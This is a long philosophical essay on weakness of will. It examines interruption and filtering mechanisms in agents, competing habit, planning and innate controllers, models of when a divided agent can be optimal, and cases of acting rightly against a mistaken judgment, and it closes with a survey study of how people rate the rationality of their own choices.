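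Still, Sloman's claim is about what the mechanisms can produce, and they may not produce it in practice, just as a computer that can thrash may never do so if its load stays light. Beaudoin and colleagues go further, saying that perfect insistence and filtering mechanisms are impossible because every complex design involves trade-offs. A filter is therefore likely to make errors, but not necessarily of any particular kind. As with a threshold for reopening decisions, an agent can accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. If Ruth kept her filter almost closed, she would rarely lose control of her attention, but she might also ignore the smoke.

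The argument depends most directly on limited resources. Suppose that 40 new motives arise every hour and the agent needs two minutes to assess each. Assessing them all would take 80 minutes per hour, so the agent has to filter them. If each assessment took three seconds, the total would be only two minutes per hour. The agent could then consider nearly every motive properly as it arose, and would need quick estimates only for emergencies that allowed less than three seconds. Faster processing would remove most of the problem if nothing else changed. The problem would return if the number of motives grew with the agent's speed, or if the agent used its speed to assess each motive more thoroughly.

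Beaudoin and Sloman say that technology may reduce an agent's limits but cannot remove them. For example, a person can't be in two places at once. But such a limit only forces the agent to choose between goals. If the agent had time to assess them all before choosing, an unimportant goal could not displace an important one.

Parallel processing helps less than one might expect. Simon argued that parallel components that depend heavily on one another need a coordinator, which has to work serially. Each motive could have its own assessor, so that the coordinator received only the motives already found important. But Beaudoin and Sloman note that an agent usually assesses a goal by comparing it with its other goals. Each assessor would have to track the current plan and the other assessors' findings, so much of the need for coordination would return.

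The surroundings must also be unpredictable. If needs arose on a regular schedule, as the need for sleep does, the agent could set aside time for each and would not need interruptions. Even when needs arise less regularly, the agent can learn to handle them with fewer interruptions. Simon describes a beginner on a bicycle who keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. A skilled cyclist seldom has to, because she has learned to keep her balance while talking. If an agent's quick estimates improved in this way, its false alarms might become rare enough to defeat the inevitability claim, unless the world kept producing new kinds of situation. Simon observes that learning sometimes makes things worse, since a person who suffered for responding too late may respond too hastily next time, but this need not happen. Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka's *Perturbance* lists how a mind manages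 insistence among its questions for future research.

The held baby keeps interrupting the nursemaid only because rejecting a motive does not lower its insistence. This is a further premise that does not follow from the others. A designer might have a reason to build the agent this way, since otherwise one mistaken judgment could silence a real alarm.

### Giving planning time to a few goals

In *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, Norman (1997) proposes a design for agents that generate goals both in regular cycles and when something unexpected happens. Such an agent may have any number of goals. If too many compete for planning at once, it spends most of its effort keeping track of them and searching among them, which Norman calls cognitive overload.

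To prevent it, he attaches an alarm to each waiting goal. The alarm's strength varies with time, and opportunities and dangers can alter it. The agent spends time planning for a goal only when its alarm passes a threshold, which the agent adjusts to control how often alarms go off. The agent can therefore consider only a few goals at a time even when many are waiting. It can also delete an alarm without taking up the goal, or weaken (*mitigate*) the alarm.

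Mitigation would help the nursemaid. If each rejection halved a goal's insistence, the goal of rescuing the held baby would drop from 8 to 4 after one interruption, and could not pass a threshold of 5 again. But if the nanny then put the baby down by the ditch, the rescue would be urgent and the goal's insistence would still be too low to interrupt. The agent could restore a goal's full insistence whenever the situation changed, provided that its quick processes noticed the change. So an agent can be built to stop a rejected motive from returning repeatedly, but it may then miss a real emergency.

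Norman illustrates his mechanism with a simulated warehouse agent, which he follows from 6 a.m. on Monday to 5 a.m. on Tuesday. This run shows how the alarms behave, but one would have to compare them with other mechanisms under the same load to find out how much planning time they save and how many urgent goals they miss.

More recent work on *goal reasoning* studies agents that deliberate about which goals to pursue. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, notes that agents do not need to deliberate this way if a designer can specify the right goal for every situation in advance. Deliberation is more useful for an agent such as an unmanned underwater vehicle, which may be out of contact with its operators for weeks and run into fishnets or unexpected currents.

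In *goal-driven autonomy*, a model that Aha describes, the agent predicts the state each action should lead to and compares it with what it observes. If the two differ, the agent looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response, and then chooses which of its pending goals to pursue. A later model also lets the agent defer or drop goals, or repair a plan that has gone wrong.

Such an agent reconsiders its goals because something has surprised it, not because a motive is insistent. If Ruth worked this way and had expected a good film on Thursday, the film would not make her deliberate again. This is close to Holton's advice not to reconsider because of a temptation one has foreseen. An unforeseen temptation would still prompt the agent to reconsider, and the agent would then have to judge it well.

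Success in missions would be evidence that goal reasoning is useful, but we would learn little from it about weakness of will. In goal-driven autonomy, the agent passes the goal it selects to its planner. The model includes no separate judgment about which goal is best, so the agent has no such judgment to act against.

### From distraction to action against judgment

Suppose Ruth is at her desk and the thought of the film keeps coming back. She judges that she should write, tells herself to forget the film, and still loses twenty minutes of the next hour to thinking about it. This is perturbance but not akrasia, because she has not chosen to think about the film.

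To become akratic, she must first act on the motive. Beaudoin and colleagues distinguish a motive's insistence from its intensity, which is how strongly it drives behaviour, and a motive can have much of one and none of the other. She must also still judge, as she presses play, that it would be better to write; otherwise she has made a slip or changed her mind. Finally, she must be able to keep writing, which is less likely the more completely the motive controls her. The infatuated diarist, who tried hard to think of other things and failed, seems to have been unable to stop rather than weak-willed.

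A reasonable interruption can also lead to akrasia. Ruth follows the smell of smoke to a burnt pan, deals with it, and sits down in the kitchen. Her plan to write is still a good one, but she now has to take it up again. If she never thinks of it, that is another slip. If she remembers the report, thinks she should go back to it, and stays in the kitchen although she could get up, she is akratic. Akrasia can also take place entirely in thought, as when she sits at her desk and deliberately daydreams about the film while judging that she should be writing.

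Perturbance can make Ruth more likely to give in because it creates more occasions for her to do so. If she has a 2% chance of giving in each time she thinks of the film, her chance of giving in at least once is about 22% over twelve thoughts. If mitigation reduced the number of thoughts to three, her chance would be about 6%. But if she never acted on a motive she had rejected, she could think of the film all evening without giving in. Akrasia doesn't require perturbance either, since Austin's diner takes his second portion of ice cream calmly. Ruth can act on a goal she has considered and rejected only if something other than her deliberation, such as a habit, can drive what she does.

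## Several decision systems in one agent, and whether such division can be optimal

Many psychologists and neuroscientists think that people and other animals have several *controllers*, processes that each assign values to options and can drive action without the others. If one controller produced Ruth's best judgment and another moved her hand to the remote control, she could act against her judgment without any mistake in her reasoning. Some mathematical models suggest that the best design for a limited agent may be a divided one, even though such an agent looks badly designed.

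### Planning, habit and innate responses

In Brains Blog's roundtable on weakness of will, the philosopher Julia Haas describes three controllers that researchers distinguish in *reinforcement learning*, the study of how agents learn from rewards which actions to take. The planning controller represents possible actions and their consequences as a branching tree and looks for the best branch. The habit controller stores a value for each action in each familiar situation and gradually adjusts it with experience, without representing the action's consequences. The innate controller makes an animal approach whatever promises reward and withdraw from whatever threatens harm. Researchers call this controller Pavlovian, but Haas explains in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) that they mean the dog's untrained salivation at food, not its learned response to a bell.

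Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth has watched television on most evenings for years. An evening of television has usually been worth 10 units to her and an evening of work 4, so these are the values her habit controller has stored. After each evening, it moves the value of what she did one fifth of the way towards the value she has just experienced:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (experienced value − old value).

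This week a new client wants a report every morning, and each missing report loses her 12 units. Her planning controller can use this fact at once, valuing an evening of television at 10 − 12 = −2 and an evening of work at 4. But the stored values are still 10 and 4, so if habit controls what she does, she watches television although planning ranks it lower. Even if she feels the whole loss the same evening, the stored value of television falls only to 7.6 after the first evening, then to 5.7, 4.1 and 2.9 after the next three. She would watch television on four evenings before her habit changed.

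Experimenters use this difference to tell the two controllers apart. Haas describes work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained rats to press a lever for a reward and then made the reward unattractive by pairing it with a noxious substance. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, which suggests they were acting on the outcome they expected from pressing. Rats with much longer training kept pressing, as expected if a stored value controlled their behavior.

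An agent that reassesses its goals is especially likely to have outdated habits. When Ruth decides that a satisfied client matters more than a free evening, her planning can follow the new ranking immediately, but her stored values change only as she acts and experiences the results. Each reassessment may therefore begin a period in which the two controllers disagree, and if she reassesses often enough, these periods may overlap.

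### How one controller takes over from another

Haas takes her account of how the controllers share control largely from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), who proposed that the controller with the less uncertain values directs the choice. Each controller partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its own predictions are. Planning usually directs the choice in unfamiliar situations, where stored values are based on little experience. Habit usually directs it in complex but familiar situations, where searching a long tree of possibilities takes a lot of computation and can introduce errors. The proposal fits the rats' behaviour, because longer training makes stored values more certain.

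What matters for weakness of will is that control depends on estimated accuracy and not on how much reward a controller predicts. In Ruth's case, planning puts work 6 units above television, while habit puts it 6 units below. Suppose that the planning estimate has a variance of 9 and the habit estimate a variance of 4, where a larger variance means more uncertainty. Habit then takes control and she watches television. She would do so even if she combined the two estimates, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance, because the result would be

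(6/9 − 6/4) ÷ (1/9 + 1/4) ≈ −2.3.

But the variance of 4 describes how reliable the habit was before the new client appeared. If Ruth raised it to 100 to allow for the change, planning would take control, and the combined estimate would be about +5 in favour of work. She goes wrong because her estimate of the habit's reliability is out of date, and an agent with two controllers need not have that fault. A designer could make every reassessment of goals raise the uncertainty of the stored values it affects. The agent would then plan more often and act more slowly for a while, but it would not follow a habit that conflicts with its reassessment.

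The innate controller is harder to correct because experience need not weaken its response. Pigeons peck at a lit key that signals food, and many keep pecking even when each peck cancels the food. Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, simulated this competition between innate responses and learned actions, both in a task where responding cancels the reward and in a maze, and found that innate responses could make the agent perform much worse.

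A simple version of such a competition shows why. Suppose a bird has learned that pecking brings 0 units of food and holding back brings 10. Let *V* be the average amount of food it expects when the key lights up, and let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the innate response. The strengths of the two actions are

pecking: (1 − *w*) × 0 + *wV*

holding back: (1 − *w*) × 10.

If the bird always held back, *V* would be 10, so with *w* = 0.6 pecking would have a strength of 6 and holding back only 4. The bird therefore pecks and gets no food. This lowers *V* and weakens the urge to peck, so the bird holds back and gets food, which raises *V* again. Its behaviour settles around the point where the two strengths are equal, at *V* = 6.7. The bird then pecks on about a third of occasions and loses a third of its food, even though it has learned which action brings food. If *w* were below one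 half, it would never peck.

### Haas's kinds of weakness of will

Haas assumes that planning produces a person's judgments, so on her account weakness of will occurs when habit or an innate response directs the choice instead. She thinks weakness of will takes several forms.

Habit explains one of Davidson's examples. A man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He concludes that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. Brushing has been worthwhile on so many nights that its stored value is high, even though tonight it isn't worth the trouble. Haas does not expect him to feel compelled, since the values that move him are his own. She also expects this kind of weakness to correct itself. After getting up once or twice and suffering for it, he would stop. Ruth's four evenings of television fit this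 description, but the correction works only if her circumstances stay the same long enough. If her goals changed again on the fifth evening, she might have to start learning again.

In Haas's *pruning-based* weakness, an innate response cuts off part of the decision tree during planning. She cites an experiment in which Huys and colleagues found that people stopped exploring a series of actions if it contained a large loss early on. Suppose writing starts with an unpleasant hour worth −10 and later brings 30, while the film brings 8 now and −3 tomorrow. Writing is better by 20 to 5, but if the unpleasant hour stops Ruth from exploring that branch, she evaluates only the film. A strong attraction can have the same effect. Haas thinks that the ice cream cuts off the alternatives for Austin's diner, who can then take a second portion calmly because he has nothing else to consider.

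If the diner is no longer considering the alternatives, however, he may not be judging that one of them is better. Haas replies that a person may remain aware of options that one of his decision systems has dropped. That is possible, but he can be aware of an option without judging it better. If Ruth never finished evaluating the report, she was hasty, in Aristotle's sense, rather than akratic. She would be akratic only if she had already reached her judgement and still held it when the innate response cut the search short.

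Haas also recognises an *inhibitory* kind of weakness, in which a person either cannot move or acts almost compulsively. Such cases may fall outside akrasia because the person may not be free. She counts the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as weak-willed, since many kept giving what they believed were electric shocks while visibly in severe distress. In one version of the experiment, two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, and 19 of 20 participants stopped at that point. That makes it less plausible that those who continued in other versions were unable to stop, although the disagreement may have made stopping possible.

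Haas maintains in her doctoral dissertation (2014) that the different kinds of weakness are psychologically indistinguishable. If so, Ruth could not tell by introspection whether habit or an innate response had moved her. An experimenter could try to find out by changing one thing at a time, for example making television worthless to her while leaving the sight of the screen just as inviting.

Zina Ward, another contributor to the roundtable, objects that a theory of this kind counts too many actions as weakness of will. Someone who sets out for a friend's birthday party may find herself driving to work out of habit. Planning does not control what she does, but she is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. Ruth's slip in front of the television was like this. Haas therefore needs to add that the person must be aware of her verdict as she acts against it. The man brushing his teeth meets this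 condition, but the driver does not.

With that condition, Haas explains how akrasia can happen in an agent with several controllers, but she does not show that every agent able to reassess its goals must have several. An agent that could act only on the output of its planning would be immune to the kinds of akrasia she describes, however slowly it planned.

### Moors on competing goals

Agnes Moors, a psychologist who also took part in the roundtable, doubts that habits explain much weak-willed behaviour. In the models she criticises, habit controls behaviour by default because it is simple and automatic, and goal-directed thinking intervenes only when a person has enough time, capacity and motivation. On this account, a smoker who wants to quit keeps smoking because the sight of cigarettes triggers the habit and her health goal is too weak to prevent it. Moors thinks goal-directed processes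 can also be automatic. In her model, both kinds of process run in parallel and compete, and the goal-directed one should normally win because it is just as automatic and responds better to changes in an action's consequences.

Part of her evidence is that habits are hard to produce in the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues failed in all five of their attempts to find evidence of habit learning in people. Several earlier studies that seemed to find habit learning had used a game that turned out to be unsuitable for detecting it. Animals seek a drug regardless of its value mainly when only one action is available, and they soon stop doing so when they experience the devalued drug again.

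Moors also points out that an action may serve a goal the experimenter has not thought of. People under stress sometimes keep eating when they are full, perhaps to relieve the stress. This looks like a habit because food has lost its value for them. But behaviour that persists after one of its outcomes loses value may still be driven by another outcome.

On Moors's view, the smoker's conflict is between two goals. Suppose a cigarette has a 90% chance of giving the smoker 5 units of relief now, while skipping it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving her 10,000 units of harm later. Smoking has an expected value of 4.5 and skipping has an expected value of 1, so she smokes, even though she cares far more about her health than about relief. Moors suggests that every decision in such a series could be optimal and the series could still lead to a bad result. This would not happen if the estimates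 were right and the harms added up, because a series of worthwhile cigarettes would be worthwhile as a whole. So if the result is bad, either the smoker left something out, such as how each cigarette affects her wish for the next, or smoking many cigarettes does more harm than the sum of the harms of each.

Moors concludes that some apparently weak-willed behaviour is really strong-willed, since it serves a goal that is more valuable or easier to achieve. But an action can serve a goal without the agent judging it best. If the smoker takes both relief and health into account, concludes that she should not smoke, and smokes anyway, she is still akratic. Her conscious weighing of goals would then disagree with an unconscious one. The competing accounts make different predictions about Ruth. If she learned that tonight's film was dreadful, a goal-directed process should stop her from turning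 it on, whereas a habit might not.

### Sotala's subagents

Kaj Sotala, writing on the website LessWrong, describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no simple chain of command. He draws on a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Different brain systems send "bids" for or against an action, and signals returning from the basal ganglia inhibit the weaker systems until one action dominates. A system's bids may get more weight if, for example, it has predicted well in similar situations or deals with immediate danger.

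In one of his examples, a person habitually checks his phone when bored, although on reflection he places more value on letting his mind wander. Checking the phone still gives him enough momentary satisfaction to reinforce the habit. To use invented numbers, planning might bid 8 for leaving the phone alone, with a weight of 1, while habit bids 5 for checking it, with a weight of 2. Habit would win 10 to 8. The person could change the result by vividly imagining what he hopes to gain, which might bring in further bids, or by practising the alternative until it also became a habit.

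Other subagents, which Sotala calls *protectors*, try to prevent past disasters from happening again. Eric grew up in a home where disagreement was unsafe, so a protector makes him agree to whatever people ask. This leaves him with too many commitments, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for things. Later, a third produces exhaustion, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Each new protector solves a problem that the previous one created. Sotala thinks such arrangements work tolerably for most people but may fail badly when a person's surroundings change.

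He infers that akrasia is disagreement between subagents. In his view, a person fails to change a habit because only some of their subsystems consider the change a good idea, and the system's overall judgment is that the old behaviour should continue. But if "overall judgment" means the sum of the weighted bids, nobody could ever act against it, because the bids also determine the action. That would rule out akrasia by definition, as Hare's account of commands threatened to do. The person with the phone has reached a verdict about what is best, and it remains his verdict even when a stronger bid determines what he does.

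The theory does make a prediction that does not depend on the phrase. Sotala expects people to change even old habits quickly when the alternative is clearly better and the benefits show soon, and slowly when there is real uncertainty about which is better. Testing this would require measuring each system's bid without inferring it from what the person did.

### Whether the best design can contain conflict

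In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole system is designed for a single purpose. Conflict within a collective can therefore arise even when natural selection acts only on the collective. This is a possible answer to the puzzle of why evolution produced minds in conflict with themselves, when a seamless decision process seems better.

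A much simpler example shows how a limit can have this effect. An animal can either eat or drink. Its hunger is 1 or 4, its thirst is 2 or 3, and all four combinations are equally likely. Eating is worth as much as its hunger, and drinking as much as its thirst. The limit is that one of its two advisory parts detects only hunger and the other only thirst. Each part recommends an action with some strength, and the animal follows the stronger recommendation.

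If the hunger part always recommends eating and the thirst part always recommends drinking, the animal gets 2, 3, 4 and 4 units in the four cases, an average of 3.25. The parts disagree every time. For them to agree in every case, neither recommendation could ever change, because the hunger part's can depend only on hunger and the thirst part's only on thirst. The animal would then always eat or always drink, and would average 2.5 units. When each part can respond only to its own need, the best design therefore has parts that disagree.

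The example also shows that disagreement between an agent's parts implies little about weakness of will. The animal's parts always disagree, yet it always does what is best for it. If it could judge what to do, its action would match its judgment whenever the judgment was correct. One could even describe the parts as two gauges, and then there would be no conflict to explain. Letting one part detect both hunger and thirst would remove both the limit and the disagreement, without reducing the animal's average of 3.25.

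The best system possible under given limits can have imperfections other than this kind of conflict. One is systematic mistakes, which an organism repeats predictably and which do not come from uncertainty or missing information. *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (Livnat and Pippenger, 2008) uses a model of networks with very many components to show that the best possible decision-makers will make such mistakes for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on computational complexity. Loosening the limits a little would therefore usually not remove the mistakes. But an agent can make a systematic mistake by forming a wrong verdict and acting on it, without any gap between judgment and action. To support the optimality claim, the mistakes would have to occur between the verdict and the action.

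### Divided agents that outgrow unified ones

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, give protection against damage as a different reason for dividing an agent. They compare two ways of connecting three modules. In the *unitary* architecture, every module is connected to every other, so a fault in any of them affects what the agent does. In the *modular hierarchical* architecture, two advisory modules that are not directly connected to each other each recommend an action. A third, the motivational module, carries out the recommendation closer to its own reference action.

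Harmful mutations accumulate over generations and only rarely reverse. The more of them that affect behaviour, the lower an agent's chances of surviving and having offspring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each module independently has a 10% chance of being faulty. A unitary agent behaves correctly only if all three are sound, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. A modular agent behaves correctly if both advisers are sound, whatever the state of the motivational module. It also does so if only one adviser is sound and a sound motivational module picks that one. Its probability is

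0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972,

or about 97%.

Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment a population of modular agents has a strictly higher long-run growth factor than a population of unitary agents, whatever the initial size of each population. This holds even if the modular agents use no less energy. In equilibrium, many of the modular agents have advisers that disagree, but only a trivial fraction behave differently as a result. In the invented example, 18% of agents have one sound and one faulty adviser, but nine tenths of these still behave correctly.

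If the environment fluctuates, the unitary agent responds more precisely but uses more energy, and the modular agent does better only if its own precision is above a critical level. Conflict also shows more in behaviour. Bisin and Iantchev argue that this is useful because it spreads the population's risk when agents cannot detect a change in their surroundings.

Suppose that agents who behave in a certain way double in number in good years and halve in bad years, and that good and bad years alternate. If every agent behaves this way, the population does not grow in the long run. If half of each generation instead behaves in a way for which the good and bad years are reversed, the population grows by a quarter every year.

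However, this benefit goes to the population, and half of its members do badly each year. Those who do badly are not acting against their own judgment, because the model contains no judgment apart from the motivational module's choice, which the agent always carries out. The advantage in a stable environment also depends on harmful mutations. Without them, both architectures carry out the best action by assumption, so a modular agent would do better only if it used less energy. An agent that could detect and repair its own faults would gain much less from being divided.

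Division can also help an agent learn. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave simulated agents the task of keeping a set of bodily variables at healthy levels. Some agents were collections of subagents, each dedicated to a separate need, and others were single learners responsible for every need. Across a variety of environments, the divided agents were much better at satisfying their overall needs. One possible reason is that if the food moves but the water stays where it was, only the food subagent has to learn anything new. But agents in such a task are scored on how well they meet their needs, which measures the value of division and not the value of acting against a verdict.

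A good division doesn't have to involve conflict either. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) compares many arrangements of decision-making units with limited resources and reports that, for a wide range of goals and limits, hierarchies with specialists at the lower levels and coordinators above them generally do better than the others. The specialists can each handle a different part of the problem, in which case they need never recommend different actions for the same situation.

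### From conflict between parts to action against judgment

A group of conflicting parts can act as coherently as a single agent. The essay *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a financial market where people with different aims trade only when nobody loses by it. No one can lead such a market through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The essay also suggests why an agent might need conflicting parts. An animal facing a predator may have to fight or flee before it has time to plan for both, so it prepares the two responses in parallel and chooses when it sees how strong the predator is. With more time, it could use the same machinery to plan one response after the other. If this conjecture is right, some internal divisions exist only because an agent has to act quickly.

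To show that such division can be optimal, we need a case in which the agent has reached a verdict and could act on it, but does better overall with a design that sometimes lets another system determine its action. Saving effort on deliberation is not enough. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) calculates how often a slow, deliberate system should override a fast, automatic one, given that it steps in only if the automatic system does not choose the best option often enough. Suppose the automatic system picks the better of two options 75% of the time, and the required rate is 90%. The deliberate system must then take over on 60% of occasions, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The agent still chooses the worse option on 10% of occasions, which may be acceptable because it avoids having to deliberate on the other 40%.

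But if the deliberate system was not used on those occasions, the agent had no best judgment to act against. Once the agent has deliberated and reached a verdict, it has already spent the effort, so following the habit saves nothing. If the habit is still the better guide, an agent that knew this would take it into account in its verdict.

The claim that such division can be optimal is more plausible once we count the effort of carrying out a judgment. In the Brains Blog roundtable, Chandra Sripada argues that people have a faculty of will, which normally follows judgment but can also let an appetite override it. He identifies this faculty with what psychologists call *cognitive control*, the ability to regulate one's habits, attention and thoughts. According to a theory he endorses, the brain continually estimates whether exercising control is worth the effort. People are not aware of this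 estimate and form their practical judgments by a separate, conscious process, so the estimate and the judgment may conflict.

Suppose that over a hundred evenings Ruth always judges that she should write. Writing is better than television by 6 units on seventy of them and by only 1 unit on the other thirty. Each time she overrides her habit of watching television, the effort lowers the evening's value by 2 units, which she doesn't count when she judges what to do. Assume that the unconscious calculation is accurate and doesn't lower an evening's value, but that making its result available to her judgment would lower it by 0.2 units.

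| Design | Evenings against her judgment | Total gain over always watching |
|---|---|---|
| She always overrides the habit | 0 | 250 |
| She overrides it only when the effort is worthwhile | 30 | 280 |
| She includes the effort in her judgment | 0 | 260 |

The design with thirty gaps between judgment and action does best. If she included the effort in her judgment, she would watch television on the same thirty evenings and judge it best to do so. This would remove the gaps but leave her 20 units worse off.

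The example shows that an optimal design can have gaps, but it doesn't show that human beings have such a design. The result depends on how accurate the hidden calculation is. If errors in it left her following the habit on ten of the seventy evenings when writing was much better, her total would fall to 240, and she would do better by always overriding the habit. The result also depends on how much her total is reduced by passing information from one part of the agent to another. If there were no reduction, including the effort in her judgment would give her the same 280 units, and there would be no reason to prefer the design with the gaps.

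## When the judgment is mistaken and the action is right

On the thirty evenings when writing was not worth the effort, Ruth did better by acting against her judgment, which had left out the effort. A judgment can also leave out much more important things. The example philosophers discuss most comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

### Huck, Emily and Uncle Bob

Huck, a white boy running away from a violent father, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up believing that slaves are property, so he concludes that helping Jim escape robs Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that he ought to turn Jim in. He sets off to do it, but when two armed men ask who is on the raft, he lets them think it is his father, sick with smallpox, and they leave. Afterwards he still believes he has done wrong.

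Jonathan Bennett used the case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) to distinguish sympathy from moral judgment. Sympathy may lead someone to help a person in distress, or even to think that he ought to, but it is only a feeling about that person's plight. Someone who accepts a bad morality but follows his sympathies instead will see himself as weak, like a mother who cannot bear to let the doctor near her sick, frightened baby.

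Philosophers use the term *inverse akrasia* for cases where an agent does the right thing by acting against a mistaken judgment. Aristotle discusses a sophistical argument that folly and incontinence together make a virtue, since the fool misjudges what is good and then fails to act on that judgment. Huck Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but doesn't do it. If his two faults had merely cancelled out, he would deserve no credit, but those who admire him think he was responding to something real about Jim.

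*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) offers another reading, in which Huck has a moral incapacity. If he could not betray Jim, he was not free to follow his judgment, so he was not akratic. Huck's explanation, that he tried to speak up and wasn't man enough, fits both readings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Nomy Arpaly that does not depend on slavery or a bad morality. Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should continue. But her talents do not suit chemistry, and she is very different from the students who thrive in the programme. One day she quits on impulse because of how she feels, though she still judges that she should stay. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because her best judgment is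 only one of her beliefs, and quitting fits better with most of her other beliefs and desires.

Arpaly compares two imperfect ways of acting. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she says that a person may be significantly irrational if they follow their best judgment and only trivially irrational if they do not. The post gives the example of Uncle Bob, who has absurd opinions but lives sensibly because he never acts on them. If he did, he would be a fanatic. He would be more rational still if he gave up the opinions.

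One commenter objected that a judgment is a person's best guess about what to do, so if she thinks option A has a 90% chance of winning, it is rational for her to choose A, even if B then wins. The blogger replied that this person was wrong about the result but may have been right about what her evidence supported, whereas Emily is wrong about what her own evidence supports. The reply is good, but it covers only judgments that misread reasons the agent already has.

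Emily could not follow Arpaly's view as advice, because if she decided that she ought to act against her best judgment, that decision would become her best judgment. Arpaly therefore distinguishes an account of rationality, which explains when people are rational, from an instruction manual, which tells them how to be rational. A designer is less restricted than the writer of a manual, because a designer can decide which of an agent's processes may cause it to act without giving the agent advice.

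### What feelings can register

Emily's case raises the question of how feelings could be a better guide than deliberation. Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, points out that emotions sometimes alert people to real and important reasons that they cannot put into words. This can happen even when a person consciously and justifiably judges that there are no such reasons. Someone who acts against her judgment in such a case may still have deliberated carefully.

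Tappolet (2003), in *Emotions and the intelligibility of akratic action*, suggests that emotions are perceptions of value that do not require concepts. A person might feel that a situation is dangerous much as she might see a shade of blue she has no name for. If her feeling conflicts with her judgment, the judgment may be wrong. Tappolet also thinks an emotion can make an akratic action intelligible, and she is unsure whether "cool" akrasia, which involves no emotion, exists. Austin's diner, who calmly takes a second portion of ice cream, is therefore harder for her to explain than Huck.

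But feelings, like perceptions, can be mistaken. If Ruth feels bored with her report, she may have sensed that the client will never read it, or she may only want to see the film. The mother in Bennett's example feels as strongly as Huck does, but her feeling misleads her, because her baby needs the doctor. Jones and Tappolet explain how a feeling could carry information that a judgment lacks. To know whether a particular feeling does, we would have to know how often feelings of that kind have been right.

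### Whether going against one's judgment is always irrational

Davidson and many others call akrasia irrational because the agent's action does not cohere with her judgment. Alison McIntyre objected in 1990 that a person may be more sensitive to reasons than she can recognise, and so may do what she has most reason to do without believing that she has. Robert Audi took a position in between, holding that acting against one's judgment always counts against an action's rationality, but that other things can outweigh it.

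McIntyre later made a similar argument about broken resolutions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who gives in to the very desire he resolved to withstand has failed to manage himself, which is always a defect in how he proceeded, but she thinks it would be too severe to call every such failure irrational. Holton imagines a person who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, he has failed at self-management, but holding out at any cost would be far less rational. McIntyre adds that if akrasia were always irrational, people would have a perverse incentive to rationalise. Ruth could escape the charge by persuading herself, as she reached for the remote control, that the film was best after all.

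Traditionalists can grant that such people sometimes do the right thing, but they reply that anyone who disregards her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do has reasoned badly and succeeds only by luck. As Agolli explains in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), Maria Lasonen-Aarnio develops this reply by arguing that an akratic person who does better than her judgment still shows a bad disposition, because she would have ignored a correct judgment just as readily. If Emily quits whenever she feels restless, she will leave good programmes as well as bad ones.

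This argument assumes that people cannot have a disposition to ignore only their bad judgments. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks they normally can't, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect. Jones, however, thinks emotions can provide something like this sensitivity. They therefore disagree partly about how selective people's feelings are, which is an empirical question.

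Another objection is that an agent who acts against her judgment does not govern herself. Tamar Schapiro describes weak-willed people as giving up their role as deliberators and letting an instinctive part of themselves take over. Tappolet replies in *Emotions, Reasons, and Autonomy* that people act freely only if they determine their actions themselves, so if akratic actions can be free, at least some of them come from the agent herself and not from an alien part of her. Someone who agrees with Watson that weak-willed people cannot resist their desires will deny that akratic actions can be free. Even if every such action is the agent's own, neither other people nor her later selves can rely on an agent who often doesn't do what she has decided to do.

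### How people rate their own choices

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about these cases. Messerli, Fink and Reuter (2022), in *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, analysed answers from 505 people about choices they imagined making. Some imagined being on a diet when a colleague brought in their favourite pastries. Others imagined lying on the couch with a job application letter to write as a favourite film started. Participants rated the value of each option, all things considered, from 0 to 10, then said what they would do and rated how rational their choice was, from −3 to 3. The researchers assumed that most people would think they ought to keep to the diet or write the letter.

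Of the 121 participants who chose the pastry or the film, 54 had rated the other option higher, compared with 19 of the 384 who chose the diet or the letter. In a second study, 302 people considered a version in which the letter was due at midnight, so watching the film meant missing the deadline. Their average ratings of their own rationality were as follows.

| Choice | It matched their valuation | It went against their valuation |
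|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | 2.43 | 0.50 |
| Watch the film | −0.50 | −1.71 |

People considered themselves less rational when they went against their own valuation, but what they chose mattered more. In the first study, the choice had about four times as large an effect as going against the valuation (effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.09). People who wrote the letter despite valuing the film more rated themselves more rational than people who valued the film more and watched it. In the second study, 28 people chose the film after rating the letter higher, and only 3 of them wanted to change their decision when asked.

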